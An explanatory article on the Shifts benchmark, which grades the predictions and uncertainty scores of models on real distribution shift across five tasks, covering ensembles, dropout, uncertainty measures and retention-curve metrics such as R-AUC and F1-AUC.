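# The Shifts benchmark: testing uncertainty estimates on real distribution shift

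## What the Shifts benchmark tests

Shifts is a set of five benchmarks that measure how machine learning models behave on data that differ from their training data. The tasks are predicting the weather, translating English into Russian, predicting how vehicles will move, outlining multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, and estimating the engine power of a cargo ship. The first three appeared in 2021 and the other two in 2022. All five use data from services, hospitals or vehicles in real operation. For every input, a model must give a prediction and an uncertainty score, which is higher when the model is less sure, and the benchmark grades the two together.

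### Distribution shift

The usual way to test a model is to train it on a random part of the collected data and count its errors on the rest. The result predicts later performance only if later data resemble the collected data, and often they do not. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

A self-driving car may use a model to predict where nearby vehicles will be over the next five seconds. *Introducing the Shifts Challenge*, a post by OATML, the Oxford research group that helped organise the benchmark, describes moving such a model from clear days in Moscow to snowy days in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where the streets have a different layout, drivers have different habits, and snow changes how cars brake and turn. A random sample of the Moscow scenes includes none of these differences, so a good score on it gives little information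 about how well the model would predict in Ann Arbor.

One response is to make the model robust, so that its accuracy falls little when the data shift. The other is to make it give a warning when it is likely to be wrong, so that the car can slow down or pass control to a human operator. The organisers want both. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shifts*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, that conditions in the world vary too much for anyone to collect data on all of them, so some failures will always remain. In *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) conclude from the "no free lunch" theorem that no model can be robust to every shift. The practical argument is stronger, because the theorem concerns all conceivable problems and does not show that a model cannot be robust to the particular shifts a car or a hospital meets. Warnings cannot replace accuracy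 either, since a model that flags every case leaves all the work to people.

### Why accuracy and warnings share one test

According to Malinin and colleagues, most earlier work tested robustness and uncertainty estimates separately. To test robustness, researchers compared a model's error on ordinary test data with its error on shifted data, and judged the model with the smaller increase to be more robust. To test uncertainty estimates, they checked whether the scores could be used to distinguish shifted inputs from ordinary ones. One exception, according to the 2022 paper, was an earlier benchmark on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, which assessed both. The organisers call the two tests "two halves of a common whole", and their main criticism is of the uncertainty test.

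A shifted input is not necessarily hard to predict. OATML gives two examples from driving. A few Moscow scenes may have extremely dense traffic, and a model trained in Moscow may predict them badly, so its uncertainty should be high there even though the city is familiar. Some scenes in Tel Aviv look much like Moscow, and the model may predict them well. A test of whether uncertainty detects unfamiliar cities would count a confident, correct prediction in Tel Aviv as a failure.

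The organisers' weather results show how detecting shifted data differs from detecting errors. Their reference model for cloud and precipitation is an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models trained separately on the same task. On the final test data, it predicts the correct class out of nine for 68.2% of the records that match its training conditions and 46.7% of the shifted records. A detector that flagged every shifted record and no others would get a perfect score on the older test. But nearly half of its alarms would fall on correct predictions, and it would miss the roughly 37% of the model's errors that occur on unshifted data (calculated from the published accuracies and set sizes).

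Shifts therefore compares each uncertainty score with the error of the prediction it came with. Malinin and colleagues start from the premise that uncertainty should rise with the degree of shift and should therefore indicate how likely and how large an error is. The driving cases show that one can hold without the other, and the benchmark's main metrics test only whether uncertainty indicates error. These metrics use retention curves, which plot a model's performance as its predictions are handed to a human, starting with the most uncertain. The 2021 paper also reports how well the uncertainty scores detect shift, as a secondary measurement.

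Malinin and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that the benchmark does not measure whether anyone can act on an uncertainty score. They write that it is unclear how to show a clinician the uncertainty at each point of a brain scan so that it helps rather than distracts, or how a program that plans ship routes would use the uncertainty of a power estimate. A model could therefore do well on Shifts even if its uncertainty estimates did not help a radiologist.

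### Data, knowledge and total uncertainty

The benchmark's papers distinguish two sources of uncertainty in a model's predictions. Data uncertainty (also "aleatoric") comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. Malinin and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches a T-junction without signalling, where an observer can't know whether it will turn left or right. Knowledge uncertainty (also "epistemic") comes from a lack of relevant training data, as when a car drives in a city whose roads it has never recorded. Disagreement within an ensemble is a measure of knowledge uncertainty, because models trained on many similar examples tend to agree, while their predictions diverge on unfamiliar inputs. Total uncertainty combines data and knowledge uncertainty.

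An ambiguous T-junction in Moscow involves no shift, but it carries high data uncertainty, and a prediction there may well be wrong. A score built only to detect unfamiliar inputs would not flag it.

### What a model may know about the shift

Malinin and colleagues assume that nobody knows, during training or at test time, whether or how the data have shifted. They made this assumption to imitate deployment, where conditions change without warning.

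Each dataset has an official division, its canonical partition, into a training set, a development set for building and tuning models, and an evaluation set that organisers hold out for the final score. The development and evaluation sets each contain matched data, which come from the same conditions as the training set ("in-domain" in the papers), and shifted data, which come from conditions absent from it ("out-of-distribution" or "out-of-domain"). The shifted data also differ between the two sets. In the vehicle task, for example, the shifted development scenes come from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin, and the shifted evaluation scenes come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, so a model tuned closely to the first three places is still tested on two new ones.

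The datasets carry labels that describe the shift, such as the climate of a weather station, the city of a driving scene or the presence of slang in a sentence. Researchers can use these labels afterwards to find out where a model failed, but not to build the model. This restriction affects which methods suit the benchmark. For example, the organisers left invariant risk minimisation out of the reference models they trained and published as baselines, partly because this training method needs to know which environment each example came from.

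In the 2021 competition, participants received the training and development sets with labels from the start, according to the timetable in Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge*. The organisers withheld only the evaluation labels until they announced the results. Teams could therefore study the development shift as closely as they liked, but the test was still protected because the evaluation set had a different shift.

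### How Shifts differs from WILDS and ImageNet-C

The benchmark most similar to Shifts is WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with real shifts. The 2022 Shifts paper counts ten datasets in it: six of images, three of text and one of molecules. According to that paper, WILDS assumes access at training and test time to a "domain label", a tag that identifies the source of an example. OATML give the example of the model of camera that took a picture. A method can use these tags to look for patterns that hold across all the cameras and discard those that hold for only one. Malinin and colleagues doubt that the tags are available in many real settings. They also point out that WILDS has been used only to test how well models generalise and adapt, although its data could be used to test uncertainty too.

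That view comes from people promoting their own benchmark, and their first point has a limit. A hospital usually knows which scanner produced an image, so a label would be easy to get for some of the benchmark's own shifts. Withholding the label makes the test harder, but not always more realistic.

Unlike Shifts, ImageNet-C uses artificial distribution shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* to measure how well image classifiers withstand common kinds of image corruption. It includes three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotations or occluded objects, according to *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019). OATML objects that such synthetic shifts produce images far from those a model would encounter in use.

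The objection is fair, but with artificial damage the experimenter knows exactly what changed. A move from Moscow to Tel Aviv changes the road layout, the traffic laws and how people drive all at once, so the experimenter can't tell which of them caused a fall in accuracy. The organisers seem to have recognised this problem. For the ship task in 2022, they supplemented the real dataset with a synthetic one, using power values from a physics model, to test combinations of speed and weather that a real ship rarely or never meets.

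### From Yandex to an independent project

Shifts began as a joint project of Yandex, a Russian technology company, and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. Yandex Research names Andrey Malinin, then at Yandex, as lead organiser; Yarin Gal of Oxford and Mark Gales of Cambridge helped design the competition. Yandex funded the dataset, and its weather, translation and self-driving divisions supplied or annotated the data. Most research on uncertainty at the time used small tables or image classification, and the organisers wanted industrial-scale tasks with other kinds of data. They launched the dataset with a competition, which ran from July to November 2021 as part of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

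According to the competition's site, the challenge has become an independent international collaboration. The collaboration, called the Shifts Project, produced the 2022 extension with partners including DeepSea, a company that optimises ship routes, and the universities of Basel and Lausanne. A second competition used the extension's two new tasks.

### The five tasks

The table lists the sizes of the canonical training, development and evaluation partitions, in that order, combining matched and shifted data. The row for the ship covers only the real data.

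| Task | Input | Output | Source of shift | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather (2021) | 123 features for one place and time, mostly from three forecast models | Air temperature, or one of nine classes of cloud and precipitation | Other months of the year; snowy and polar climates | 3,129,592 / 100,000 / 1,137,731 records |
| Translation (2021) | An English sentence | Russian translations | Informal Reddit comments in place of mostly news and parliamentary prose | About 62 million / 3,359 / 6,063 sentence pairs |
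| Vehicle motion (2021) | A road map and five seconds of recorded traffic | Possible paths of a vehicle over the next five seconds | New cities; rain, sleet and snow | 388,406 / 36,605 / 36,804 scenes |
| Brain lesions (2022) | A 3D magnetic resonance scan in two contrasts | A label for each point of the scan, lesion or not | A new hospital, with its own scanner, annotators and patients | 33 / 32 / 107 scans |
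| Ship power (2022) | Speed, draught, time since the last hull cleaning, wind and sea | Power at the main engine's shaft | Stronger wind; later years, with growth on the hull and drifting sensors | 530,706 / 36,736 / 94,454 records |

The ship data contain half a million records, but these come from one vessel at one-minute intervals, so neighbouring records are nearly alike and the dataset is less varied than a reader might expect from its size. The lesion task has so few scans that, according to Malinin and colleagues, a model nearly always works under some degree of shift, even on data that nominally match its training set. The full weather dataset has 10 million records and the full vehicle dataset has 600,000 scenes. The canonical partitions use only part of these, and researchers can divide the full data in other ways to study a different shift.

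The proportion of shifted data also varies. It is about half of the evaluation set for the weather, translation and ship tasks, but 27% for vehicle motion and 69% for brain lesions (calculated from the published counts). A score over a whole evaluation set therefore gives shifted data much more weight in some tasks than in others. According to the 2022 paper, with any fixed set of samples, a model may also do well by luck on the shifts that were collected and fail on others. The paper therefore recommends putting more trust in a finding that holds across all the tasks than in one that appears in a single task.

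## How to get an uncertainty score from a model

A model can supply its own uncertainty score, or a researcher can calculate one from several predictions for the same input. The Shifts baselines include four methods, which differ mainly in the number of models to train and how many times each model has to run.

### Single models, dropout and ensembles

The option that needs the least computation is a single model that predicts a distribution rather than one value. A classifier already does this by giving each class a probability. For a quantity such as temperature, the model predicts a mean and a variance, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the true values. Apart from a constant, this loss is ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²), where y is the true value, μ the predicted mean and σ² the predicted variance. If the prediction is three degrees off, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 4.5,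 a variance of 9 gives 1.6 and a variance of 81 gives 2.25. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so the model learns to predict a large variance for the kinds of input where it makes large errors. The predicted variance mainly reflects data uncertainty, and because the model learns it only from the training data, it may be far too small in unfamiliar conditions.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Normally all the units stay on after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps the random switching and runs a single trained network several times on the same input, so the predictions vary slightly. For the brain scans, Malinin and colleagues used a dropout rate of 50% and five runs. Dropout can also make predictions worse. On matched development scans, it lowered the average score for overlap with the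 experts' outlines from 68.5% to 59.7%, even before any repeated runs.

The members of an ensemble usually differ only in their random seeds. In a neural network, the seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. An ensemble of N members takes roughly N times as much computation to train and run as a single model, and N times as much storage, although the members can train in parallel. Malinin and colleagues trained their weather models, which are built from decision trees, in under eight hours on an ordinary laptop, whereas their translation models took about 48 hours on eight V100 graphics processors.

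An ensemble of dropout networks, with each network run several times, takes the most compute. Ten networks with five runs each need 50 runs per prediction. Malinin and colleagues justify the combination with earlier work on how networks train, which found that separately trained networks reach quite different solutions, while dropout produces variations around one of them.

The 2022 paper compares all four options on the real ship data, with ten networks in each ensemble. The last column of the table gives R-AUC, the area under the retention curve, which is lower when the errors are smaller or the uncertainty scores identify them better. M is the number of networks and S is the number of dropout runs.

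| Method | Networks to train and store | Runs per prediction | R-AUC, real ship data (10⁵ kW²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 10.97 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | S | 10.00 |
| Ensemble | M | M | 9.52 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | M | M × S | 9.28 |

On these figures, one dropout network achieved about two thirds of the improvement of a ten-network ensemble. For neural networks predicting temperature, the share was only about 30% (both calculated from the published scores). In the vehicle task, a single dropout network of one type did better than five ordinary networks of the same type, with an R-AUC of 10.22 against 10.57. So dropout is worth trying before training an ensemble, but you can't reliably predict from one task how much it will help on another.

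### Measures for numerical predictions

Several predictions still have to become one score. Suppose there are M models, model m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and μ̄ is the average of the means. The benchmark uses three measures:

- **Variance of the means:** (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)². This is the disagreement between the models, and so a measure of knowledge uncertainty.
- **Total variance:** the variance of the means plus the mean of the predicted variances, (1/M) Σ σₘ². The second term is the data uncertainty.
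- **Expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL):** the average of KL(pₘ‖pₙ) over all pairs of models, where pₘ is the distribution that model m predicts. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. EPKL also measures knowledge uncertainty.

If three models predict 10, 12 and 14 degrees, each with a variance of 1, the average is 12. The variance of the means is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67, and the total variance is 3.67.

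Unlike the variance of the means, EPKL accounts for how precise each prediction is. For two normal distributions with means μₘ and μₙ and the same variance σ², the KL divergence is (μₘ − μₙ)²/(2σ²). In the example, the average over all nine ordered pairs, including each model with itself, is 2.67. If each model predicted a variance of 4 instead of 1, the variance of the means would still be 2.67, but EPKL would fall to 0.67, because a two-degree gap between means matters less when each prediction has a standard deviation of two degrees.

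### Measures for class probabilities

For classification, let pₘ be the class probabilities from model m and p̄ their average over the models. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, is highest when all classes are equally likely. The table applies five measures to two ensembles. In the first, one model gives probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). In the second, both models give (0.5, 0.5).

| Measure | Formula | Opposed models | Undecided models |
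|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Largest value in p̄ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the average | H(p̄) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mutual information | H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) | 0.37 | 0 |
| EPKL | Average of KL(pₘ‖pₙ) over all pairs | 0.88 | 0 |
| Reverse mutual information | (1/M) Σ KL(p̄‖pₘ) | 0.51 | 0 |

Confidence and entropy measure total uncertainty, so they can't distinguish the two ensembles. (Confidence needs a minus sign to serve as an uncertainty score.) Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual models. The opposed models each have an entropy of 0.33, so most of the uncertainty in their average comes from disagreement. The undecided models agree completely, so all of their uncertainty is data uncertainty.

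*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) introduced reverse mutual information, which equals EPKL minus mutual information. It is convenient for outputs such as translated sentences because a researcher can estimate it from the ensemble's combined output without sampling from each member. Of these three measures of ensemble disagreement, only mutual information splits total uncertainty cleanly into a data part and a knowledge part.

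The best measure depends on its purpose. In the weather task, total uncertainty was better at finding errors, and knowledge uncertainty was better at finding shifted data. All three disagreement measures are zero for a single model, so in the lesion task Malinin and colleagues scored single models by entropy and ensembles by reverse mutual information. An ensemble's advantage in R-AUC there may come partly from the change of measure.

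### Why the organisers chose ensembles

Malinin and colleagues give three reasons for using ensembles as baselines. Ensembles usually improve accuracy under shift while providing uncertainty scores with a clear interpretation, they work on almost any task with little adaptation, and they need no information about the shift during training. The researchers knew of no other approach with all three properties. The main drawback they named was the computing power and memory that ensembles require.

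These are good reasons for choosing a baseline, but the first leaves open why ensembles should help under shift. In 2021, Malinin and colleagues argued that each member of an ensemble learns different spurious correlations (patterns that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere), so averaging the members' predictions partly cancels the effects of these correlations.

### Whether spurious correlations cancel

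The argument works only for errors that differ between members. Suppose each model's error has a shared part b and an individual part with mean zero and variance v, and the individual parts are independent. The expected squared error is b² + v for one model and b² + v/M for the average of M models. With a shared error of three degrees and an individual variance of 4, averaging ten models reduces the expected squared error only from 13 to 9.4.

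The uncertainty score has the same weakness, because disagreement between members doesn't reveal a mistake they all make. In this example, the expected variance of the means is 3.6, and it would still be 3.6 if the shared error were zero.

Experiments suggest that networks often do learn the same pattern. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the trained network had learned to use only the digits, the simpler half. It did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the digits between images, and its performance did not change when they shuffled the photographs. Ensembles did not solve the problem on the datasets in the paper.

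*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang and Dziugaite, 2023) shows theoretically that a spurious feature with little enough noise relative to its signal almost entirely determines the network's output on most examples. A new random seed does not change how noisy a feature is, so ensemble members trained on the same data are likely to rely on the same spurious feature. The cancelling argument is more plausible when several features are about equally easy to learn, since members with different seeds may then learn different features.

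Researchers can also make the ensemble members differ on purpose. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proposes training networks in sequence, each on inputs without the main directions that earlier networks used. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing the activation function, which transforms the output of each unit, can change whether a network relies more on the digit or the photograph in images of this kind. Varying the networks' design might therefore produce more useful disagreement than varying the seed, although that experiment did not test ensembles.

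The Shifts results allow a rough check of whether ensembles cancel the correlations that fail under shift. If they do, they should narrow the gap between performance on matched and shifted data. The table gives that gap on the evaluation sets, calculated from the published scores. The two vehicle models generate paths in different ways.

| Task and measure | Members | Gap, single model | Gap, ensemble |
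|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, root mean square error | 10 | 1.00 °C | 0.85 °C |
| Translation, BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) | 3 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| Vehicle motion, behavioural cloning, average error of the best path | 5 | 0.255 m | 0.237 m |
| Vehicle motion, deep imitative model, same measure | 5 | 0.183 m | 0.190 m |
| Brain lesions, UNET network, overlap score | 5 | 11.8 points | 11.4 points |
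| Ship power, neural network, root mean square error | 10 | 689 kW | 664 kW |

Ensembles improved accuracy on both matched and shifted data in every row, but they closed more than a tenth of the gap between the two only for temperature. This suggests that most of the benefit of ensembles under shift is the same accuracy improvement they bring on ordinary data. Spurious correlations shared by the members could explain the remaining gap, but some shifted data may also be harder to predict.

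Malinin and colleagues warn that a model for the ship task could learn a spurious correlation because ships rarely travel fast in severe weather. All members of an ensemble train on the same records, so they could all learn it. On synthetic data that cover all combinations of speed and weather evenly, an ensemble of ten neural networks had a squared error only about 8% lower than a single network's, but an R-AUC about 20% lower (calculated from the published scores). The larger drop in R-AUC means that the ensemble's uncertainty scores were noticeably better at identifying where the errors were.

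### Evidence from other studies of ensembles

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) supports the organisers' choice. It compares four methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes: a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble (an ensemble of neural networks) and BatchEnsemble, which needs less computation than a deep ensemble and whose members share most of their weights. The deep ensemble had the best accuracy and calibration, and was best at separating familiar from unfamiliar images. But on heavily corrupted images its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 57.5% and it became badly overconfident, with the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy rising from under 1 percentage point to about 21.

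*Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (2025) tests whether a deep ensemble's uncertainty grows with the size of a shift. The test data came from quantum systems whose Rabi frequency, the rate at which they oscillate between states, differed from the training value. Uncertainty almost always rose as the difference grew, and knowledge uncertainty was the part most likely to rise.

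The results on tabular and graph data are less favourable. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), BatchEnsemble gave better uncertainty scores than a deep ensemble on a shifted version of the Adult dataset. The method with the highest knowledge uncertainty was different on each of three datasets, so a higher score from one method than from another does not necessarily mean the input is less familiar.

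*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks that make predictions about linked items. The researchers created a shift by splitting the items by how closely their neighbours were connected to each other. With or without the shift, ensembles of five models gave uncertainty estimates little better than those of one model. Ensembling also failed to help the deep imitative model on the Shifts vehicle task, where going from one network to five worsened R-AUC from 14.32 to 15.16. Ensembles are a reasonable default, but anyone using one should first check it against a single member, because an ensemble takes several times the compute.

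### Alternatives that run a single model

Several methods aim to match an ensemble's uncertainty scores while running only one model. Distance-aware networks give higher uncertainty to inputs far from the training data. Their architecture must preserve distances between inputs, so that the network doesn't represent an unfamiliar input much like a familiar one. In 2021, Malinin and colleagues wrote that single-model methods of this general kind had only recently become comparable to ensembles.

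A Prior Network imitates an ensemble by predicting a distribution over possible predictions, with a wide spread where the members of an ensemble would disagree. It needs shifted examples during training to learn when the spread should be wide, so it is a poor fit for Shifts, whose training sets contain only matched data.

Ensemble distribution distillation avoids this requirement by training an ordinary ensemble first, then training one Prior Network to reproduce the members' average prediction and their disagreement. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) applies the idea to tasks such as machine translation. The distilled network needs only as much compute per prediction as a single model, but the developer still has to train the whole ensemble. The network also learns its uncertainty from the members' disagreement, so it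 can't learn about errors they all share.

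## How to score errors and uncertainty together

Shifts uses four measures to grade a model's predictions and uncertainty scores. R-AUC is the area under an error-retention curve, F1-AUC is the area under an F1-retention curve, and F1 at 95% retention is one point on that F1 curve. ROC-AUC measures how well the uncertainty scores separate shifted inputs from matched ones. R-AUC alone decided the leaderboard in the second competition, according to the Shifts Challenge's *Evaluation procedure*.

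### The error-retention curve

To draw the curve, researchers let the true answers stand in for those of the human expert:

1. Sort the predictions by uncertainty score, highest first.
2. Replace the first prediction with the true answer, which sets its error to zero.
3. Add up the errors that remain and divide by the size of the full sample, including the replaced prediction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 down the list until the expert has taken over everything.
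5. Plot the results against the share of predictions the model kept. The area under this curve is R-AUC.

Take five predictions with squared errors of 9, 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and suppose the uncertainty scores put them in exactly that order.

| Predictions kept | Sum of remaining errors | Sum divided by five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.5 | 2.90 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
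| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With straight lines between the points, the area is 0.6. If the scores put the errors in the opposite order, the expert reaches the largest error last, so the curve stays high until the end and the area is 2.3. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the uncertainty scores.

An error adds to the area until the expert takes over that prediction. If eₖ is the error of the k-th prediction on the sorted list and N is the number of predictions, then R-AUC = (1/N²) Σ (k − ½)eₖ. The error of 9 therefore has a weight of ½ in the good order and 4½ in the reversed one.

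### Separating accuracy from ranking

When uncertainty scores have no relation to the errors, each error is equally likely to be at any position on the list. The average of k − ½ is then N/2, so R-AUC averages half the mean error. In the example the mean error is 2.9, so random scores give an average R-AUC of 1.45.

Readers can therefore separate the effects of error and uncertainty ranking in a published R-AUC. With random uncertainty scores, the R-AUC would be half the model's mean error, and any reduction below that comes from the ranking. The mean error has to use the same measure and data as the R-AUC, so a root mean square error must be squared first. The table shows this comparison for four baselines from the first release, on matched and shifted evaluation data together. Malinin and colleagues published the R-AUC values, and the other figures are calculated from their scores.

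| Task and error measure | Model | Half the mean error | R-AUC | Reduction from ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, squared error | Single | 2.33 | 2.32 | Under 1% |
| | Ensemble | 2.00 | 1.34 | 33% |
| Cloud and precipitation, error rate | Single | 0.223 | 0.180 | 19% |
| | Ensemble | 0.214 | 0.164 | 23% |
| Translation, 100 minus a quality score | Single | 36.6 | 34.8 | 5% |
| | Ensemble | 36.4 | 34.6 | 5% |
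| Vehicle motion (behavioural cloning), likelihood-based error | Single | 34.0 | 12.9 | 62% |
| | Ensemble | 32.6 | 10.6 | 68% |

The most surprising result is for temperature, where a single model's predicted variance was almost no better than random scores at ranking the large squared errors first. The ensemble's R-AUC was 0.99 lower than the single model's. Better predictions explain only about a third of that difference, and better ranking explains the rest. For translation, the ensemble gained almost nothing from ranking, and its slightly lower R-AUC reflects slightly better translations.

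Percentage reductions in R-AUC can't be compared across tasks, because the reduction a perfect ranking would achieve varies from task to task. If all errors were the same size, no ranking would be better than any other. When predictions are either right or wrong, the lowest possible R-AUC is half the square of the error rate, so the largest possible reduction equals the accuracy. The precipitation ensemble was right 57% of the time and reduced its R-AUC by 23%, which is about 40% of the possible reduction. For the single model, the figure was about 34% of the possible reduction. According to *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026), Vazhentsev and colleagues suggested a similar rescaling between random and perfect rankings in 2025 for a related area score. For numerical errors, calculating the largest possible reduction requires the individual errors, not just their mean.

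### The F1-retention curve

Malinin and colleagues name two weaknesses of R-AUC. When most errors are similar in size, R-AUC responds more to accuracy than to the quality of the uncertainty scores. In regression tasks, once the expert has taken over most of the predictions with systematic errors, noise in the true values dominates the rest of the curve. They added the F1-retention curve to address these problems.

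The method starts with a threshold for an acceptable error. The paper's example is a temperature forecast within one degree of the true value, and the Shifts Challenge rules set the limit for ship power at a squared error of (500 kW)². Each prediction is then classed as acceptable or unacceptable, and the size of its error no longer matters. The uncertainty scores are judged by how well they identify the acceptable predictions.

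As before, the model hands over its most uncertain predictions one at a time. Suppose it has kept n predictions, of which t are acceptable, and the full set contains A acceptable predictions. Then:

- **Precision** is t/n, the share of the kept predictions that are acceptable.
- **Recall** is t/A, the share of all acceptable predictions that the model has kept.
- **F1** is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2t/(n + A).

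In the example, let squared errors up to 1 be acceptable, so that three of the five predictions pass.

| Predictions kept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

F1 is zero when the model keeps nothing. The area under the curve, F1-AUC, is about 0.71. With the uncertainty scores reversed it would be 0.26. (Anyone coding this from the 2021 paper should note that its formula for precision, read literally, divides by one prediction fewer than it counts. The effect is negligible except in very small samples.)

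F1 at 95% retention is the value of this curve when the expert has taken over the most uncertain 5% of predictions. For a test set of 1,000 predictions, it is the F1 on the 950 with the lowest uncertainty. Malinin and colleagues chose this point because they wanted no task to reject more than 5% of its inputs.

### Why F1-AUC can fall when a model improves

The 2021 paper claims that better models have a higher F1-AUC. This is true of better uncertainty scores. If two scores rank the same predictions, and the same number are kept under each, the score that keeps more acceptable predictions has the higher F1. But better predictions don't always raise F1-AUC.

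Suppose a share a of the predictions is acceptable and the ranking is perfect, and let r be the share kept. While r is below a, every kept prediction is acceptable. Precision is 1, recall is r/a, and F1 is 2r/(a + r). Once r exceeds a, recall is 1, precision is a/r, and F1 is 2a/(a + r). The area under the rising part, from 0 to a, is 2a(1 − ln 2), and the area under the falling part, from a to 1, is 2a ln((1 + a)/(2a)). Together:

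F1-AUC = 2a(1 − ln 2) + 2a ln((1 + a)/(2a))

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) already contains an equivalent formula and the conclusion that follows from it. The derivation above independently confirms that the area peaks when about 56% of predictions are acceptable and falls as the model improves beyond that.

The next table gives values calculated from this formula and from the matching one for random scores, 2a(1 − a ln((1 + a)/a)). These values are not published results.

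| Acceptable predictions | F1-AUC, random ranking | F1-AUC, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.336 | 0.648 |
| 60% | 0.494 | 0.713 |
| 90% | 0.590 | 0.650 |
| 100% | 0.614 | 0.614 |

A model whose predictions are all acceptable gets an F1-AUC of 0.614. A model that fails on 70% of its inputs scores higher if its ranking is perfect. In the small example, F1-AUC would likewise drop from 0.71 to 0.61 if the two largest errors shrank enough to make all five predictions acceptable.

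The fall in F1-AUC comes from recall, which drops each time a model hands over a good prediction. A model with no bad predictions has only good ones to hand over. When uncertainty scores are random, F1-AUC rises steadily with accuracy, so the fall affects models that rank their errors well, which are the ones the benchmark is meant to reward.

F1 at 95% retention largely avoids the problem. With perfect ranking, it rises with the share of acceptable predictions, reaches 1 when that share is 95%, and falls only to 0.974 when all predictions are acceptable. F1-AUC is still useful for comparing uncertainty scores on the same predictions, because the share of acceptable predictions is fixed. It can mislead when comparing models of different accuracy. In the vehicle baselines, an ensemble improved both R-AUC and F1 at 95% retention, but F1-AUC barely changed.

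The score also depends on the error threshold. Tightening the threshold so that 60% of predictions are acceptable instead of 90% would raise the F1-AUC of a perfect ranking from 0.650 to 0.713 without any change to the model. An F1-AUC is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the share of predictions that pass it.

### ROC-AUC and the detection of shift

ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen matched one, with ties counting as half. Its calculation doesn't use prediction errors. ROC-AUC is 100% when every shifted input has a higher score than every matched one, and 50% when the scores are unrelated to shift.

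ROC-AUC and R-AUC can rank two uncertainty scores in opposite order. Suppose that in the five-prediction example the shifted inputs have errors of 9 and 0.25, and the matched inputs have errors of 4, 1 and 0.25. An uncertainty score that ranks the inputs from largest error to smallest, with the shifted 0.25 last, has the best possible R-AUC of 0.6. But it puts only three of the six pairs of a shifted and a matched input in the right order, so its ROC-AUC is 50%. Another score might rank the shifted 0.25 first and the 9 second, followed by the matched inputs from largest error to smallest. Its ROC-AUC is 100%, but its R-AUC is 1.13, nearly twice as bad.

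The vehicle baselines show the same thing on real data. The five-network ensemble in the earlier table had an R-AUC 68% below the random level but a ROC-AUC of only 52.1%. Malinin and colleagues suggest that high data uncertainty in all the scenes may have hidden the shift.

Papers outside Shifts often use the same name for a different test. The "Error AUROC" in *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, measures how well a score separates wrong predictions from correct ones. It doesn't account for whether the input has shifted, so it can't be compared with the Shifts figure.

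### Scores that are in order but wrong in size

Three of the measures use only the order of the uncertainty scores, and F1 at 95% retention depends only on which 5% of the scores are highest. Multiplying all of a model's variances by 100 would therefore change none of its results, but it would badly mislead a user who read the variances as a margin of error.

Here, Shifts leaves out calibration, which is whether the stated uncertainty matches the actual errors. *ShiftGuard* reports calibration separately from ranking quality, using measures such as expected calibration error, which compares stated confidence with observed accuracy.

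Even a model with flawless uncertainty estimates falls short of the curve for a perfect ranking. Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, points out that a perfect ranking requires an uncertainty score that predicts the size of each error exactly. A correct standard deviation gives only the typical size, and some predictions with a large standard deviation will turn out nearly right by luck. In the extreme case, where the noise is the same for every input, a correct model gives every prediction the same variance and so ranks them no better than chance.

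Pernot's alternative is a probabilistic reference curve, computed from errors drawn at random from distributions with the stated standard deviations. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) strongly advises against using the perfect ranking as a reference when uncertainties are given as variances or intervals. It recommends the probabilistic curve, preferably with root mean square errors, because the reference then doesn't depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

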